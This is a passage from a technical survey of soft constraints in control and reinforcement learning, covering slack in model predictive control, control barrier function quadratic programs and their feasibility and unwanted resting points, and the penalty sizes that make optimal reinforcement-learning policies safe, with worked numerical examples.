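Zeilinger and colleagues tested the scheme on an unstable system with two state variables, each limited to 5 in either direction, and an input limited to 1. The controller planned five steps ahead. In one simulation, the system remained stable even though the first variable started at 20, far outside its limit, and a disturbance of size 0.25 hit the system at every step. For disturbances of this size, the region with a stability guarantee contained every state from which the hard-constrained controller had a plan, even when that controller faced no disturbances.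 The researchers estimated this region by sampling, so its exact boundary is not proven.

The optimization problem is harder than an ordinary quadratic program because the terminal set is an ellipsoid. The faster of two solvers took an average of 13 milliseconds per plan for a chain of 6 masses connected by springs, and 57 milliseconds for a chain of 12. The controller had 500 milliseconds available.

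### Returning to a safe set

A controller designed to stabilise a system around a target can prolong a constraint violation, because it weighs returning quickly within the limits against progress towards the target. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) instead makes the controller return to a set of safe states. The method was designed for a *safety filter*, which checks the input proposed by another controller, possibly a learned one, and changes it as little as possible to keep a safe plan available.

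If no safe plan exists, the filter can first find the smallest possible total slack, then choose, from the inputs that achieve this minimum, the one closest to the proposed input. But the total may never fall. Suppose the current plan predicts a violation of 2 three steps ahead and none before that. One step later, the violation is two steps ahead and the total is still 2. A new plan can then postpone the violation again without increasing the total.

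Wabersich and Zeilinger prevent this by making the limits stricter further into the plan. If each step tightens the limit by 0.1, a state predicted three steps ahead that exceeds the original limit by 2 counts as a violation of 2.3. One step later, the same predicted state is two steps ahead and counts as 2.2. The new plan can postpone the violation only if its total violation is no more than 2.2, so the total must keep falling.

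The final state of the plan needs its own penalty, based on a *control barrier function* (CBF) that the designer supplies. This function is at most zero in a terminal safe set, and some admissible input can lower it from any nearby state outside the set. Its positive part is the terminal slack. When the plan moves forward by one step, the old final state becomes an ordinary predicted state and may incur a new penalty. The weight on the terminal slack must be large enough that the terminal penalty falls by more than this new penalty. For example, if the new penalty is at most 10 and the barrier function falls by at least 0.02, a weight above 500 is enough.

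Under these conditions, the smallest total slack is itself a control barrier function. From any state in a recovery region, the system converges to the set where the total is zero, and it never leaves that set after entering it. The theorem makes the following assumptions:

- The model is exact and continuous, and no further disturbances occur.
- The permitted inputs form a closed and bounded set, and the state limits still define a bounded set after any finite relaxation.
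- The terminal barrier function is continuous, and its safe set lies inside the strictest limits in the plan.
- The weight on the terminal slack is large enough.

The proof also relies on the global minimum of the slack problem, which a solver may miss if the problem is nonconvex. Designing the terminal function for a nonlinear system can require solving further nonconvex problems to global optimality. Wabersich and Zeilinger suggest starting the solver from many random points, but this finds the global minimum only with high probability.

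In one simulation, a car had to stay within 2 metres of the centre of its lane while travelling at about 5 m/s. The controller planned 50 steps ahead, each 0.05 seconds long, and tightened the limits by 0.004 per step. The car returned to the safe set from every tested starting point at the extremes of the recovery region.

### Disturbances of any size

A large enough gust can push the pole beyond 6 degrees, where no controller with the same motor can bring it back upright. A guarantee for disturbances of any size therefore requires either a plant that settles by itself or input limits that can also be relaxed.

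For plants that are stable without control, *A model predictive control framework with robust stability guarantees under unbounded disturbances* keeps the state limits and terminal set as hard constraints on the plan. The optimizer chooses the plan's starting state, with a penalty on its distance from the measured state.

Suppose a disturbance pushes the state to 30, but a hard-constrained plan exists only from states up to 25. With a large penalty weight, the optimizer plans from about 25 and applies the plan's first input to the real system. If the plant halves the difference between any two states that receive the same inputs, the gap of 5 between the real and planned states shrinks to 2.5 at the next step and then to 1.25, unless there are new disturbances. In general, the controller can then do at least as well by choosing a new starting state.

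This makes the system input-to-state stable from every state and for disturbances of any size. The planned state respects the limits, but the real one may not. With a penalty weight of λ, the sum of the squared violations is at most

a·D² + b/λ + c·W

where D is the initial distance from the set of states with a hard-constrained plan, and W is the sum of the squared disturbances. The constants a, b and c don't depend on λ, but they are difficult to calculate, so the bound is mainly qualitative. Even if D and W are both zero, the bound allows a small violation at any finite weight. For linear plants the penalty on the gap is quadratic, so it is not exact.

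The framework also shows how a large slack penalty can weaken the stability guarantee of ordinary soft-constrained controllers. Suppose the cost is guaranteed to fall by x² at each step, but a disturbance w can raise it by as much as (1 + μ)w², where μ is the weight of a quadratic slack penalty. The cost is then certain to fall only when the deviation |x| exceeds √(1 + μ) times |w|. The proof therefore allows deviations ten times as large as the disturbance at μ = 99, and a hundred times as large at μ = 9,999, although the actual deviations may be much smaller.

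The experiments compared the framework with three soft-constrained controllers on a simulated mass with a spring and damper. The table gives each controller's total cost relative to the framework's from three starting states, without disturbances. The first state is at the edge of the set where the hard-constrained controller has a feasible plan, and the others are 1.52 and 4 times as far from the target.

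| Controller | Edge of the set | 1.52 times as far | 4 times as far | Average computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed starting state | 100% | 100% | 100% | 3.98 ms |
| Soft states, ordinary terminal set | 100% | No plan | No plan | 7.42 ms |
| Terminal set with only input limits | 100% | 102.4% | No plan | 10.79 ms |
| No terminal set, large terminal cost | 116.2% | 109.0% | 96.7% | 6.91 ms |

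The controller without a terminal set finds a plan from every state, but its terminal cost was about a million times larger, which worsened its performance near the target. The new method avoided this problem but did not minimize violations directly. From the middle starting state, the two soft-constrained controllers that found a plan reduced the violation by 5–8%.

In a second simulation, with four connected water tanks, the disturbances gradually increased. A controller with soft state limits but a hard terminal set eventually had no feasible plan, while the new method continued to work.

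### Which guarantees each controller gives

Every row of the table except the last assumes an exact model and no further disturbances. The "feasible set" is the set of states from which the hard-constrained controller has a plan.

| Controller | Always has a plan | Stable | Returns to the limits | Never leaves them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard constraints with a terminal set | Only from the feasible set | Yes, from the feasible set | Has no plan outside the feasible set | Yes, from the feasible set |
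| All state and terminal constraints softened | Yes | Only from the feasible set, with exact weights | Not guaranteed | Only from the feasible set, with exact weights |
| Zheng and Morari's peak penalty | Yes | Yes, if the plant settles by itself | Yes, if the plant settles by itself | Not guaranteed |
| Two kinds of slack | From states that can reach the larger terminal set | Yes, from those states | Yes, from those states | Only from the feasible set, with exact weights |
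| Predictive control barrier function | Yes | Around the safe set, not a target | Yes, from the recovery region | Yes, once in the safe set |
| Relaxed starting state | Yes, after any disturbance | Yes, if the plant settles by itself | Yes, as disturbances fade | Not guaranteed |

Zeilinger and colleagues extend their scheme to handle disturbances by combining it with tube MPC. If the controller starts from a state where it can meet the tube's tightened limits, it needs slack only for unexpectedly large disturbances.

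In the two-variable example, the tube covered disturbances of up to 0.1, and additional disturbances of up to 0.15 hit the system every third step. The combined controller could find a feasible plan from far more states than a hard-constrained tube controller designed for the full 0.25. It could find one from fewer states than the scheme without a tube, because the tube reserves part of the input range for corrections, but it steered the system towards the target earlier.

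## Can safety stay hard while the performance goal gives way?

Safety can stay a hard constraint as long as the actuators can always deliver an input that satisfies the safety condition. When safety and progress conflict, the controller gives up progress, so the system may stop before it reaches its goal. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) proposed such a controller in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*. At every moment it solves a small optimization problem for the current input alone, whereas MPC plans ahead.

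### The two conditions

Suppose the state x changes over time at the rate x′ = f(x) + g(x)u, where f describes how the system moves without input and g describes the effect of the input u.

The safety condition uses a control barrier function h that is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. (The predictive version described earlier has the opposite sign.) For some positive constant α, the condition is

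h′ ≥ −αh

At the edge h is zero, so it must not fall further. Inside the set h may fall, but the maximum allowed rate shrinks as the system nears the edge. If the condition always holds, h at time t is at least h(0)·e^(−αt), so h stays positive if it starts positive. Requiring h′ ≥ 0 everywhere would also be safe, but it would forbid any movement towards the edge, which Ames and colleagues consider too restrictive. In their programs they mostly use a related function that grows to infinity at the edge.

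The performance condition uses a *control Lyapunov function* (CLF), written V, which is zero at the goal and positive elsewhere. For some positive constant c, the condition is

V′ ≤ −cV

If this always holds, V at time t is at most V(0)·e^(−ct), so the system converges to the goal.

By the chain rule, h′ equals the slope of h in x times f(x) + g(x)u, and the same goes for V′. Once the controller has measured the state, u is the only unknown and both conditions are linear in it. The controller can therefore solve a quadratic program:

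minimize u² + pδ² subject to

- h′ ≥ −αh
- V′ ≤ −cV + δ

The slack δ, with penalty weight p, softens only the performance condition. This resembles ranked relaxation with two levels, except that the top level has no slack.

If inputs are unlimited, this program always has a solution. Any input satisfies the second condition if δ is large enough. The first condition is a single linear inequality, so if u affects h′, a large enough input in the right direction satisfies it. Where u has no effect on h′, the system's own motion satisfies the condition, because h is a CBF only if it does. Ames and colleagues also prove that the chosen input varies continuously with the state if the functions are smooth enough and the input affects h everywhere inside the safe set.

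### A wall in front of the goal

Take the system x′ = u, with a wall at x = 1 and a goal behind it at x = 2. Let h = 1 − x and V = (x − 2)², and set α, c and p to 1. Since h′ = −u, the safety condition becomes u ≤ 1 − x. Since V′ = 2(x − 2)u, the performance condition without slack becomes u ≥ (2 − x)/2.

| Position x | Largest safe input | Smallest input for full progress | Chosen input | Slack δ |
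|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.46 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

Beyond x = 0, no input satisfies both conditions without slack. The system's speed is proportional to its distance from the wall, so it gets ever closer but never crosses. At the wall, the program's solution is u = 0. V equals 1 there and should be falling at a rate of 1, but it isn't falling at all, so the slack δ = 1 covers the whole shortfall. Raising p to 1,000 would raise the penalty from 1 to 1,000 without moving the system.

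In the first row, the slack is positive even though an input of 1.5 would satisfy both conditions, because a quadratic penalty is not exact. Here the unnecessary slack only slows the system slightly, but it does more harm in a system that drifts away from its goal.

### Adaptive cruise control

Ames and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car that should drive at 22 m/s but stay at least 1.8 seconds behind the car in front. If the gap is D metres and the car's speed is v, the safe set is where h = D − 1.8v is not negative, and V = (v − 22)². The car starts at 18 m/s, 150 m behind a car travelling at 10 m/s. The controller minimizes the squared acceleration plus 100δ².

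The car reached 22 m/s when the gap allowed, slowed to the leader's speed otherwise, and always kept the required headway. But it accelerated and braked uncomfortably hard because the program did not limit the wheel force.

Adding a force limit of 0.25 g, a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity, can leave the program with no solution. Suppose the car is travelling at 22 m/s and is 39.6 m behind a car at a steady 10 m/s, so that h = 0. The gap is shrinking at 12 m/s, so the car has to brake at 12/1.8 = 6.7 m/s², or 0.68 g, to stop h from falling, which is more than the limit allows.

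Ames and colleagues therefore derived two stricter barrier functions that leave room for gentle braking. If the leader keeps a constant speed, their formulas give the following minimum gaps for the same two speeds:

| Barrier function | Smallest permitted gap |
|---|---|
| Headway only | 39.6 m |
| With force limits, "optimal" | 51.3 m |
| With force limits, "conservative" | 69.0 m |

The conservative version has a simpler formula but keeps the car further back than necessary. With either version, the simulated car approached 22 m/s more slowly, braked earlier, and met both the headway and force limits.

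Ames and colleagues treated lane keeping the same way. A car at 27.7 m/s had to stay within 0.9 m of the lane's centre with a sideways acceleration of at most 0.3 g. The barrier function is the room left minus the distance needed to stop the sideways motion, much as the viability kernel accounted for stopping distance for the car that had to stop before 10 m. Both limits held in the simulation. They derived these functions by hand for two problems and left open how to construct barrier functions in general under input limits.

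### When no input satisfies the safety condition

According to *V-OCBF* (2025), the formal guarantees of standard CBF programs generally assume unlimited actuators. Even with unlimited actuators, a poorly chosen h can make the program infeasible. Suppose a car must stop before the 10-metre mark and its controller sets the acceleration. If h is 10 minus the position, h′ is minus the speed, which no acceleration can change instantly. At 9 m and 4 m/s, with α = 1, the condition requires a speed of at most 1 m/s, so the program has no solution.

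One remedy is to include the speed in h, as the braking-distance formulas do. Another is a *high-order CBF*, which *Run Time Assured Reinforcement Learning for Six Degree-of-Freedom Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) describes as differentiating the constraint until the input appears. Raising α loosens the condition inside the safe set but not at its edge, so it can't fix infeasibility there. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) proves that, for a linear system with a single quadratic barrier function and unlimited inputs, if the condition is infeasible somewhere in the safe set for one value of α, it is infeasible somewhere in the set for every value.

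For one barrier function h and a separate limit on each actuator, feasibility at the current state is easy to check by setting every actuator to the end of its range that raises h fastest and seeing whether the condition holds. *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2026) combines a feasibility test with a method that finds the smallest necessary change to the proposed input in a finite number of steps. It also covers limits on how fast the actuators can move. But such a test detects infeasibility only after the system has reached a state where the condition can't be met.

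Several barrier functions can also conflict. Suppose a boat must move right at 0.3 m/s or more to avoid one neighbour and at 0.1 m/s or less to avoid another. The boat can meet either condition alone, but no speed meets both. *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) calls conditions compatible if a single input satisfies them all, and gives an exact test for inputs without bounds. The conditions are compatible if no weighted sum of them, with non-negative weights, gives a contradiction. The boat's conditions fail this test. If u is its speed to the right, they are u − 0.3 ≥ 0 and 0.1 − u ≥ 0, and adding them gives −0.2 ≥ 0, which is false.

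Conditions that are compatible now may conflict later. In *Joint-Feasibility Margin Feedback for Bounded-Input Second-Order Control Barrier Functions*, Yang and He (2026) describe a case with acceleration-limited drones where the hard program has a solution, but its command leads to a state where two conditions conflict one step later. This is the same loss of recursive feasibility as in MPC. Their controller predicts how much margin the conditions will leave at the next step for each of nine candidate commands. It picks the candidate closest to the task that leaves enough margin, or the one that leaves the most if none does, and then solves the same hard program. This kept the margin positive in their test case, but a one-step prediction can't rule out conflicts further ahead.

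A *backup CBF* accounts for longer-term safety, much as a terminal set does in MPC. Its safe set contains the states from which a backup controller, such as full braking, would keep the system safe within the input limits. This set can be small, since it excludes states where a car can't stop in time but might still be able to swerve. *SafeSpace* (2026) combines the safe sets of several backup CBFs. Its guarantee still requires their conditions to be compatible, meaning that a single admissible input satisfies them all.

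### Resting points away from the goal

A program that always has a solution may still bring the system to rest in the wrong place, sometimes because of the slack penalty. In *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs*, Tan and Dimarogonas (2021) consider a robot in the plane with dynamics x′ = x + u, which drifts away from its goal unless controlled. V is half the squared distance to the goal, and c = 1. Far from any obstacle, the robot comes to rest at a distance of √(2/p) from the goal, which is 1 at p = 2 and 0.1 at p = 200. Close to the goal, V is so small that failing to reduce it adds less to the objective than resisting the drift would.

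In this example, the least-effort input that satisfies the performance condition is u = −1.5x, and the condition's multiplier is 3 at every state except the goal. If the penalty were instead linear, wδ with any w above 3 would therefore be exact, and the robot would converge to the goal.

Tan and Dimarogonas keep the quadratic penalty but change the other term in the objective. They first compute a nominal input that satisfies the performance condition while ignoring obstacles, then penalize deviation from that input instead of total effort. Where safety does not interfere, the nominal input has zero deviation and needs no slack, so the multiplier is zero and any positive weight is enough. They prove that this removes every unwanted resting point inside the safe set and makes the goal locally stable, if the chosen input varies smoothly enough with the state. By contrast, *Modified Control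 Barrier Function for Quadratic Program Based Control Design* (2025) reports that no weight guarantees local stability in the original program.

Lowering the weight p can be worse, because the robot may stop farther from the goal. In another of Tan and Dimarogonas's examples, the goal is position 0, and the edge of the safe set is 7 units away on either side when the robot is at rest. The robot stops 0.86 units from the goal at p = 10 and 2.73 units away at p = 1. At p = 0.1, there are no unwanted resting points inside the safe set, but only because the robot stops at the edge.

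Resting points can exist at the edge of the safe set whatever the weight. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada, 2020) shows this for the simple system x′ = u with one round obstacle. The goal is (0, 0), the obstacle has radius 1.5 and centre (0, 3), and V = 3x₁² + x₂²/2. A robot that arrives from above stops at the top of the obstacle, at (0, 4.5), where V is 10.1. To go round the edge, it would have to pass a point where V is about 12.2. The controller uses only the current rate of change of V, so it does not let V rise temporarily. Even a robot that started at (4, 4), well away from the obstacle, failed to reach the goal.

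The shape of V determines how many paths end at the resting point. If V is half the squared distance to the goal, it falls as soon as the robot moves to either side, so the resting point is unstable. In Tan and Dimarogonas's simulations with such a V and a similar obstacle, all but one of the paths avoided the resting point. Reis and colleagues instead use an extra hard constraint to rotate V as the robot nears the obstacle. Tan and Dimarogonas object that this method assumes, without proof, that the larger program has a solution.

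In this setting, a continuous controller must fail to reach the goal from some starting points. Some paths pass the obstacle on the left and others on the right, and a continuous controller can't send the robot both ways from the line that divides them. A designer can at best make the resting point unstable, so that almost every path reaches the goal. *Characterization of Safe Stabilization and Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions via Zubov Equation Formulation* (2026) notes that, with bounded obstacles, continuous feedback that is both safe and stabilizing may not exist even when a smooth CLF and CBF exist.

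Safety filters have the same problem, although they have no slack on performance. Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, show that a filter can create stable unwanted resting points for a large class of nominal controllers, even if the safe set is convex. It can also produce endless cycles or paths that run off to infinity. For linear systems with several constraints, *Stability Analysis in Multi-Constraint Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (2026) proves that a resting point where the filter is active must lie on the boundaries of the active constraints, so a designer can look for such points there. *Regions of Attraction of CBF-Based Safety Filters for Stable Planar Linear Systems* (2026) studies which starting points still lead to the goal and how the filter's settings change that set.

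Adjusting the nominal controller can help. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) trains this controller together with its filter. In one example, where the safe set is a disk, the initial controller had two unwanted resting points on the edge, one of them stable. After training, neither appeared and every simulated path reached the goal, though simulations can't prove that no such point remains.

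If the goal lies inside the safe set, another option is to choose V so that it never conflicts with h. *When are safety filters safe?* (2025) gives a condition under which such a V exists, and the program then has a solution even with δ fixed at zero. For systems with one input, *Universal Formula Families for Safe Stabilization of Single-Input Nonlinear Systems* (2026) derives explicit formulas for controllers that satisfy the conditions on both V and h.

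### Errors in the model

The controller computes h′ from a model, so the true h′ may be lower. Suppose an unmodelled wind adds 0.1 to x′ in the wall example. The controller still applies u = 1 − x near the wall, so the system comes to rest at x = 1.1, where the input and the wind cancel. With α = 10 it would rest at 1.01. The violation is bounded because h is negative beyond the wall, where the condition requires h to rise. Ames and colleagues prove that a barrier function defined beyond the safe set makes that set attractive in this way. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) extends the theory to model errors.

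As in MPC, the designer can tighten the condition to allow for errors of a known size. Requiring h′ ≥ −αh + 0.1 would keep the system behind the wall in this wind, but would stop it at 0.9 on a calm day with α = 1. *Reach-Stabilize Control of Control-Affine Systems with Unknown Affine Parameters* (2026) adds margins to both conditions to allow for unknown parameters. It keeps both conditions hard, so it has to assume that the program has a solution.

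### Softening the safety condition as a last resort

If no admissible input satisfies the safety condition, a program that enforces it as a hard constraint returns no input. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) therefore adds slack to the safety condition as well as the performance goal, and keeps only the input limits hard. The program then always has a solution, but *Universal Barrier Functions for Safety and Stability of Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) points out that a program with slack on both conditions guarantees neither safety nor stability.

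The usual penalty on this slack is quadratic and therefore not exact. In the wall example with p = 1, a quadratic safety penalty of weight 10 lets the system rest at x = 1.13, and a weight of 100 lets it rest at x = 1.02. If the designer also raises p to 100 to speed up progress, the resting point moves to 1.41, whereas p had no effect on safety when the safety condition was hard.

When p = 1, the largest multiplier on the way to the wall is about 4.2, so a linear penalty on the safety slack would be exact here with any weight above that. The multiplier at the wall itself is 4p, so raising p to 100 would raise the required weight to at least 400.

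Another way to avoid needless violations is to add slack only when the hard-constrained program has no feasible solution. *Distributed Control Barrier Functions for Safe Multi-Vehicle Navigation in Heterogeneous USV Fleets* (2026) does this for uncrewed boats, which may start too close together or drift towards each other in wind and currents. It adds heavily penalized slack only to the constraints that make the program infeasible, so that the boat moves away as fast as it can. In the spacecraft inspection work, the designer decides in advance which constraints may be relaxed.

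*A Closed-Form Control for Safety Under Input Constraints* (2024) instead multiplies the slack by h. In the wall example, this would change the condition to u ≤ (1 + μ)(1 − x), where μ is the slack. A larger μ lets the system approach the wall faster, but at the wall the condition is still u ≤ 0. Because this softens only the limit on approach speed, it works only if the actuators can always satisfy the hard condition at the edge.

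The amount of slack can also serve as a warning. *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Balanced Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses it as one of the signals for shifting a vehicle's controller between performance and safety. *V-OCBF* reports that its slack stayed close to zero in experiments, because the method accounts for input limits when it learns the barrier function. But the robot navigation work notes that, with a quadratic penalty, positive slack does not prove that no safe input existed. To find out, the controller has to test the hard condition separately.

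## Is there a finite penalty that makes an optimal policy safe?

In a deterministic system, a finite penalty is enough if rewards are bounded and failure always occurs within a fixed time once it becomes unavoidable. In a stochastic system where the designer accepts a small probability of failure, a penalty for each failure generally gives the wrong policy, but an L1 penalty on the amount by which the failure probability exceeds the accepted level gives the right one. Both results assume that training finds the best policy exactly.

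### A penalty for reaching a failure state

Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, define failure as reaching any of a set of forbidden states, after which the run ends. The designer subtracts a penalty p from the reward when this happens. Massiani and colleagues ask when every optimal policy of the penalized problem is safe from all states in the viability kernel (those from which the system can still avoid failure for ever) and also earns as much as any safe policy can. They prove that this holds for every p above some finite threshold. They make four assumptions:

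- The dynamics are deterministic.
- The reward is bounded, and the total is discounted.
- Outside the viability kernel, failure comes within at most T steps, whatever the policy does.
- The penalized problem has an optimal policy.

The proof compares the two sides of the kernel's edge:

1. A policy that stays inside the kernel never incurs the penalty. Because the reward is bounded, its total is at least some fixed number, whatever the value of p.
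2. A policy that leaves the kernel fails within T steps, so the discounted penalty is at least γᵀp. Its other rewards are bounded, so a large enough p pushes its total below any chosen number.
3. Choose p so that leaving is always worth less than staying, including the reward for the step that leaves. Any policy that leaves can then earn more by following the same path up to that step and staying safe afterwards, so no optimal policy leaves.
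4. Every optimal policy is therefore safe and incurs no penalty. It must also have the highest reward among the safe policies, since otherwise one of those would beat it.

Raising p further only lowers the value of leaving, so larger penalties keep the property.

This is an exact penalty in the sense of the earlier theorem. The constraint requires the discounted risk, which is γᵏ for a failure after k steps and zero for a safe run, to be at most zero. Since this risk is never negative, penalizing all of it is the same as penalizing its excess over zero. The weighted-sum penalty and the L1 penalty are therefore equal when the limit is zero, but they differ for any higher limit.

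### Why delayed failures need larger penalties

Suppose staying safe pays nothing, while an unsafe action pays 1 per step for H steps and then leads to failure. The discounted rewards add up to (1 − γᴴ)/(1 − γ), and the discounted penalty is γᴴp. The unsafe action is worse only if

p > (1 − γᴴ)/((1 − γ)γᴴ)

| Steps before failure (H) | Penalty needed, γ = 0.9 | Penalty needed, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
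| 5 | 6.9 | 5.2 |
| 10 | 18.7 | 10.6 |
| 20 | 72.3 | 22.3 |
| 50 | 1,930 | 65.3 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, a penalty 50 steps ahead counts for only about 0.5% of its size in the current decision. Massiani and colleagues' general formula gives slightly higher penalties, 7.9 for a delay of 5 steps and 1,931 for a delay of 50, because it includes one more reward at the moment of failure.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) proves a similar result for an agent that receives a penalty of C at every step forever after a failure. If rewards lie between r_min and r_max, the condition is C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max. With rewards between 0 and 1, the discounted total of these penalties, C/(1 − γ), matches the table exactly. However, H has to count from the unsafe action. The paper's assumption, as printed, counts from the first state in which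 failure is unavoidable, which comes one step later. If failure takes 5 steps from that state, the total penalty at γ = 0.9 has to exceed 8.8, not 6.9.

A designer can reduce the penalty needed by applying it earlier. When one doomed state leads to another, Massiani and colleagues recommend penalizing the first. Suppose failure takes 50 steps, but a sensor can detect after 5 that it is unavoidable. With γ = 0.9, a penalty at step 5 only has to exceed about 17, even if the agent keeps collecting its reward until step 50.

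A discount closer to 1 also helps in the table, but it changes the task, and it can raise the required penalty if safe behaviour has a negative reward. In one of Massiani and colleagues' examples, a robot on a shelf gets −1 per unit of time until it reaches the far end, and +1 while falling off the near end. The weight on rewards falls to about 37% over the discount's time constant, τ. By their formula, with a crossing time of 5 and a fall time of 1, the penalty must exceed 59 for τ = 0.2, 4.3 for τ = 2 and 5.0 for τ = 5. The threshold rises between τ = 2 and τ = 5 because a longer time constant counts more of the crossing's negative reward against staying safe.

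The reward function matters as well. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range, with a discount of 0.6:

- With a reward of 1 only for resting at the target, any positive penalty was enough.
- With a reward of 1 for being near the target height at any speed, the penalty had to be 111, because the satellite could collect rewards in states from which it could no longer avoid failure.
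- With a charge for high speed and thruster use instead, the penalty had to be 136, because some safe paths now had large negative totals.

The assumption about the time to failure excludes some standard models. One is the pole whose tilt doubles at each step, with a motor that can correct it by up to 6 degrees and failure defined as a tilt of 30 degrees. From 6.001 degrees, the pole reaches 30 degrees after 15 steps of full correction. From 6.000001 degrees it takes 25 steps, and the number of steps grows without limit as the starting tilt approaches 6. If tilts above 6 degrees earn a reward of 1 per step and all others earn nothing, then for any finite penalty, a policy that starts at 6 degrees gains by exceeding 6 by a small enough margin. The reward gained per unit of discounted risk has no bound, so the problem is not calm.

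Massiani and colleagues reply that such models are useful for control but unrealistic at the edge of the kernel. In a walking model, for example, some falls take infinitely many steps, which never happens to real walkers. Any model with finitely many states and actions also satisfies the assumption. I think this answers the objection in principle, but a finer grid can have longer delays and therefore need a larger penalty.

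### When every action carries some risk

If every policy has some chance of failing, no penalty can eliminate failures. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (2012) points out that an infinite penalty then gives every policy an infinite expected cost, so it can't distinguish a policy that fails once in a thousand runs from one that fails every other run. The paper proposes first maximizing the probability of reaching the goal, then comparing costs only between policies with equal probabilities. This is the same lexicographic order as in ranked relaxation.

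A large finite penalty can make the optimal policy choose the action with the lowest failure risk. If one action gives a reward of 1 with a failure risk of 0.01 and another gives a reward of 3 with a risk of 0.02, the first is optimal for any penalty above 200. It still fails 1% of the time, and raising the penalty to a million doesn't lower that rate.

Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension to random systems, meant to rule out actions whose lowest achievable probability of eventual failure is at least ε. They assume that these actions cause a failure within H steps with probability at least q. With rewards between 0 and 1, their inequalities have a solution only if γᴴq is greater than ε. But they also state that q cannot exceed ε, which would make a solution impossible. The extension can work if there is a gap in failure risk between the actions to be ruled out and the rest, for instance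 if every action's risk is either below 1% or well above 50%.

### A choice between two actions

Now suppose the designer accepts a failure probability of at most 0.005. Action A gives a reward of 1 and fails with probability 0.01. Action B gives a reward of 0 and never fails.

Let θ be the probability of choosing A. The expected reward is θ and the risk is 0.01θ, so the limit requires θ ≤ 0.5. The best policy within the limit chooses A half the time and has an expected reward of 0.5.

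A penalty of c per failure changes the objective to θ(1 − 0.01c), which is linear in θ, so its maximum is at one end unless the line is flat. An L1 penalty of weight w on the excess risk changes the objective to θ − w·max(0, 0.01θ − 0.005). This objective has slope 1 up to θ = 0.5 and 1 − 0.01w beyond, so its maximum is at θ = 0.5 for any w above 100.

| Charge or weight | Best θ with a charge per failure | Best θ with an L1 penalty on excess risk |
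|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | Any value from 0 to 1 | Any value from 0.5 to 1 |
| 101 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.5 |

At a charge of exactly 100, the even mixture is optimal, but so is always choosing A, which has twice the permitted risk. Massiani and colleagues give a similar example in which the right policy takes the unsafe action with probability 0.1. That policy is optimal only at a penalty of exactly 10, where every other probability is optimal too. They conclude that penalties alone are ill-suited to tasks that allow a non-zero risk. Their conclusion holds for a charge per failure, which is what they analyse, but not for the L1 penalty in the last column.

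The L1 penalty must apply to the policy's expected risk, not to the result of each run. A single run has either 0 or 1 failures, so its excess over the limit of 0.005 is either 0 or 0.995. Penalizing that excess in each run is the same as adding a fixed penalty per failure, and the best policy again switches from always A to always B, this time at a weight of about 100.5. To apply the penalty correctly, the designer has to know or estimate the average number of failures over many runs before subtracting the limit. An ordinary reward function cannot do this because it scores one step at a time.

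*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) also shows that in some constrained problems, no weighted combination of rewards produces the desired policy. Its method instead lets the policy observe the multiplier, which keeps changing while the agent acts. In the two-action problem, suppose the charge per failure starts at 99.5, rises by 1 after each A and falls by 1 after each B. The agent chooses A when the charge is below 100 and B when it is above. It therefore alternates between them, and its average risk is 0.005 without any random choice.

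### Why the theorem applies to longer tasks

In the two-action problem, both the reward and the risk are linear in θ, but over several steps they are usually not linear in the policy's probabilities. Suppose a robot enters a room with probability a and, once inside, takes a risky shortcut with probability b. It then takes the shortcut with overall probability ab. At a = b = 0.5, halfway between never doing either (a = b = 0) and always doing both (a = b = 1), this probability is 0.25, whereas a linear function would give 0.5.

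The standard solution is to describe a policy by its *state-action frequencies*. The frequency q(s, a) is the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s, with later steps discounted. The expected total reward is the sum of q(s, a)·r(s, a), and the expected total cost is the sum of q(s, a)·c(s, a). Both are linear in q.

The frequencies must be non-negative and must also balance in each state:

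Σₐ q(s, a) = P(start in s) + γ·Σ q(s′, a′)·P(s | s′, a′)

The left side is how often the agent acts in state s, and the right side is how often it arrives there. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) notes that these conditions are necessary and sufficient, so every q that satisfies them belongs to some policy. Dividing q(s, a) by the total frequency of state s recovers that policy, as *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025) explains. In the robot example, averaging the frequencies of the two extreme policies gives a policy that enters half the time and then always takes the shortcut, so its overall probability of taking the shortcut is 0.5, as linearity requires.

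A constrained Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions can be written as a linear program. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (2021) credits this equivalence to Eitan Altman's 1999 book on the subject. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) uses the finite-horizon version to show that an optimal policy exists whenever some policy satisfies the constraints.

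The exact penalty theorem now applies directly. Keep the balance conditions hard, since no policy can break them, and replace the cost limit d with an L1 penalty:

maximize Σ q(s, a)·r(s, a) − w·max(0, Σ q(s, a)·c(s, a) − d)

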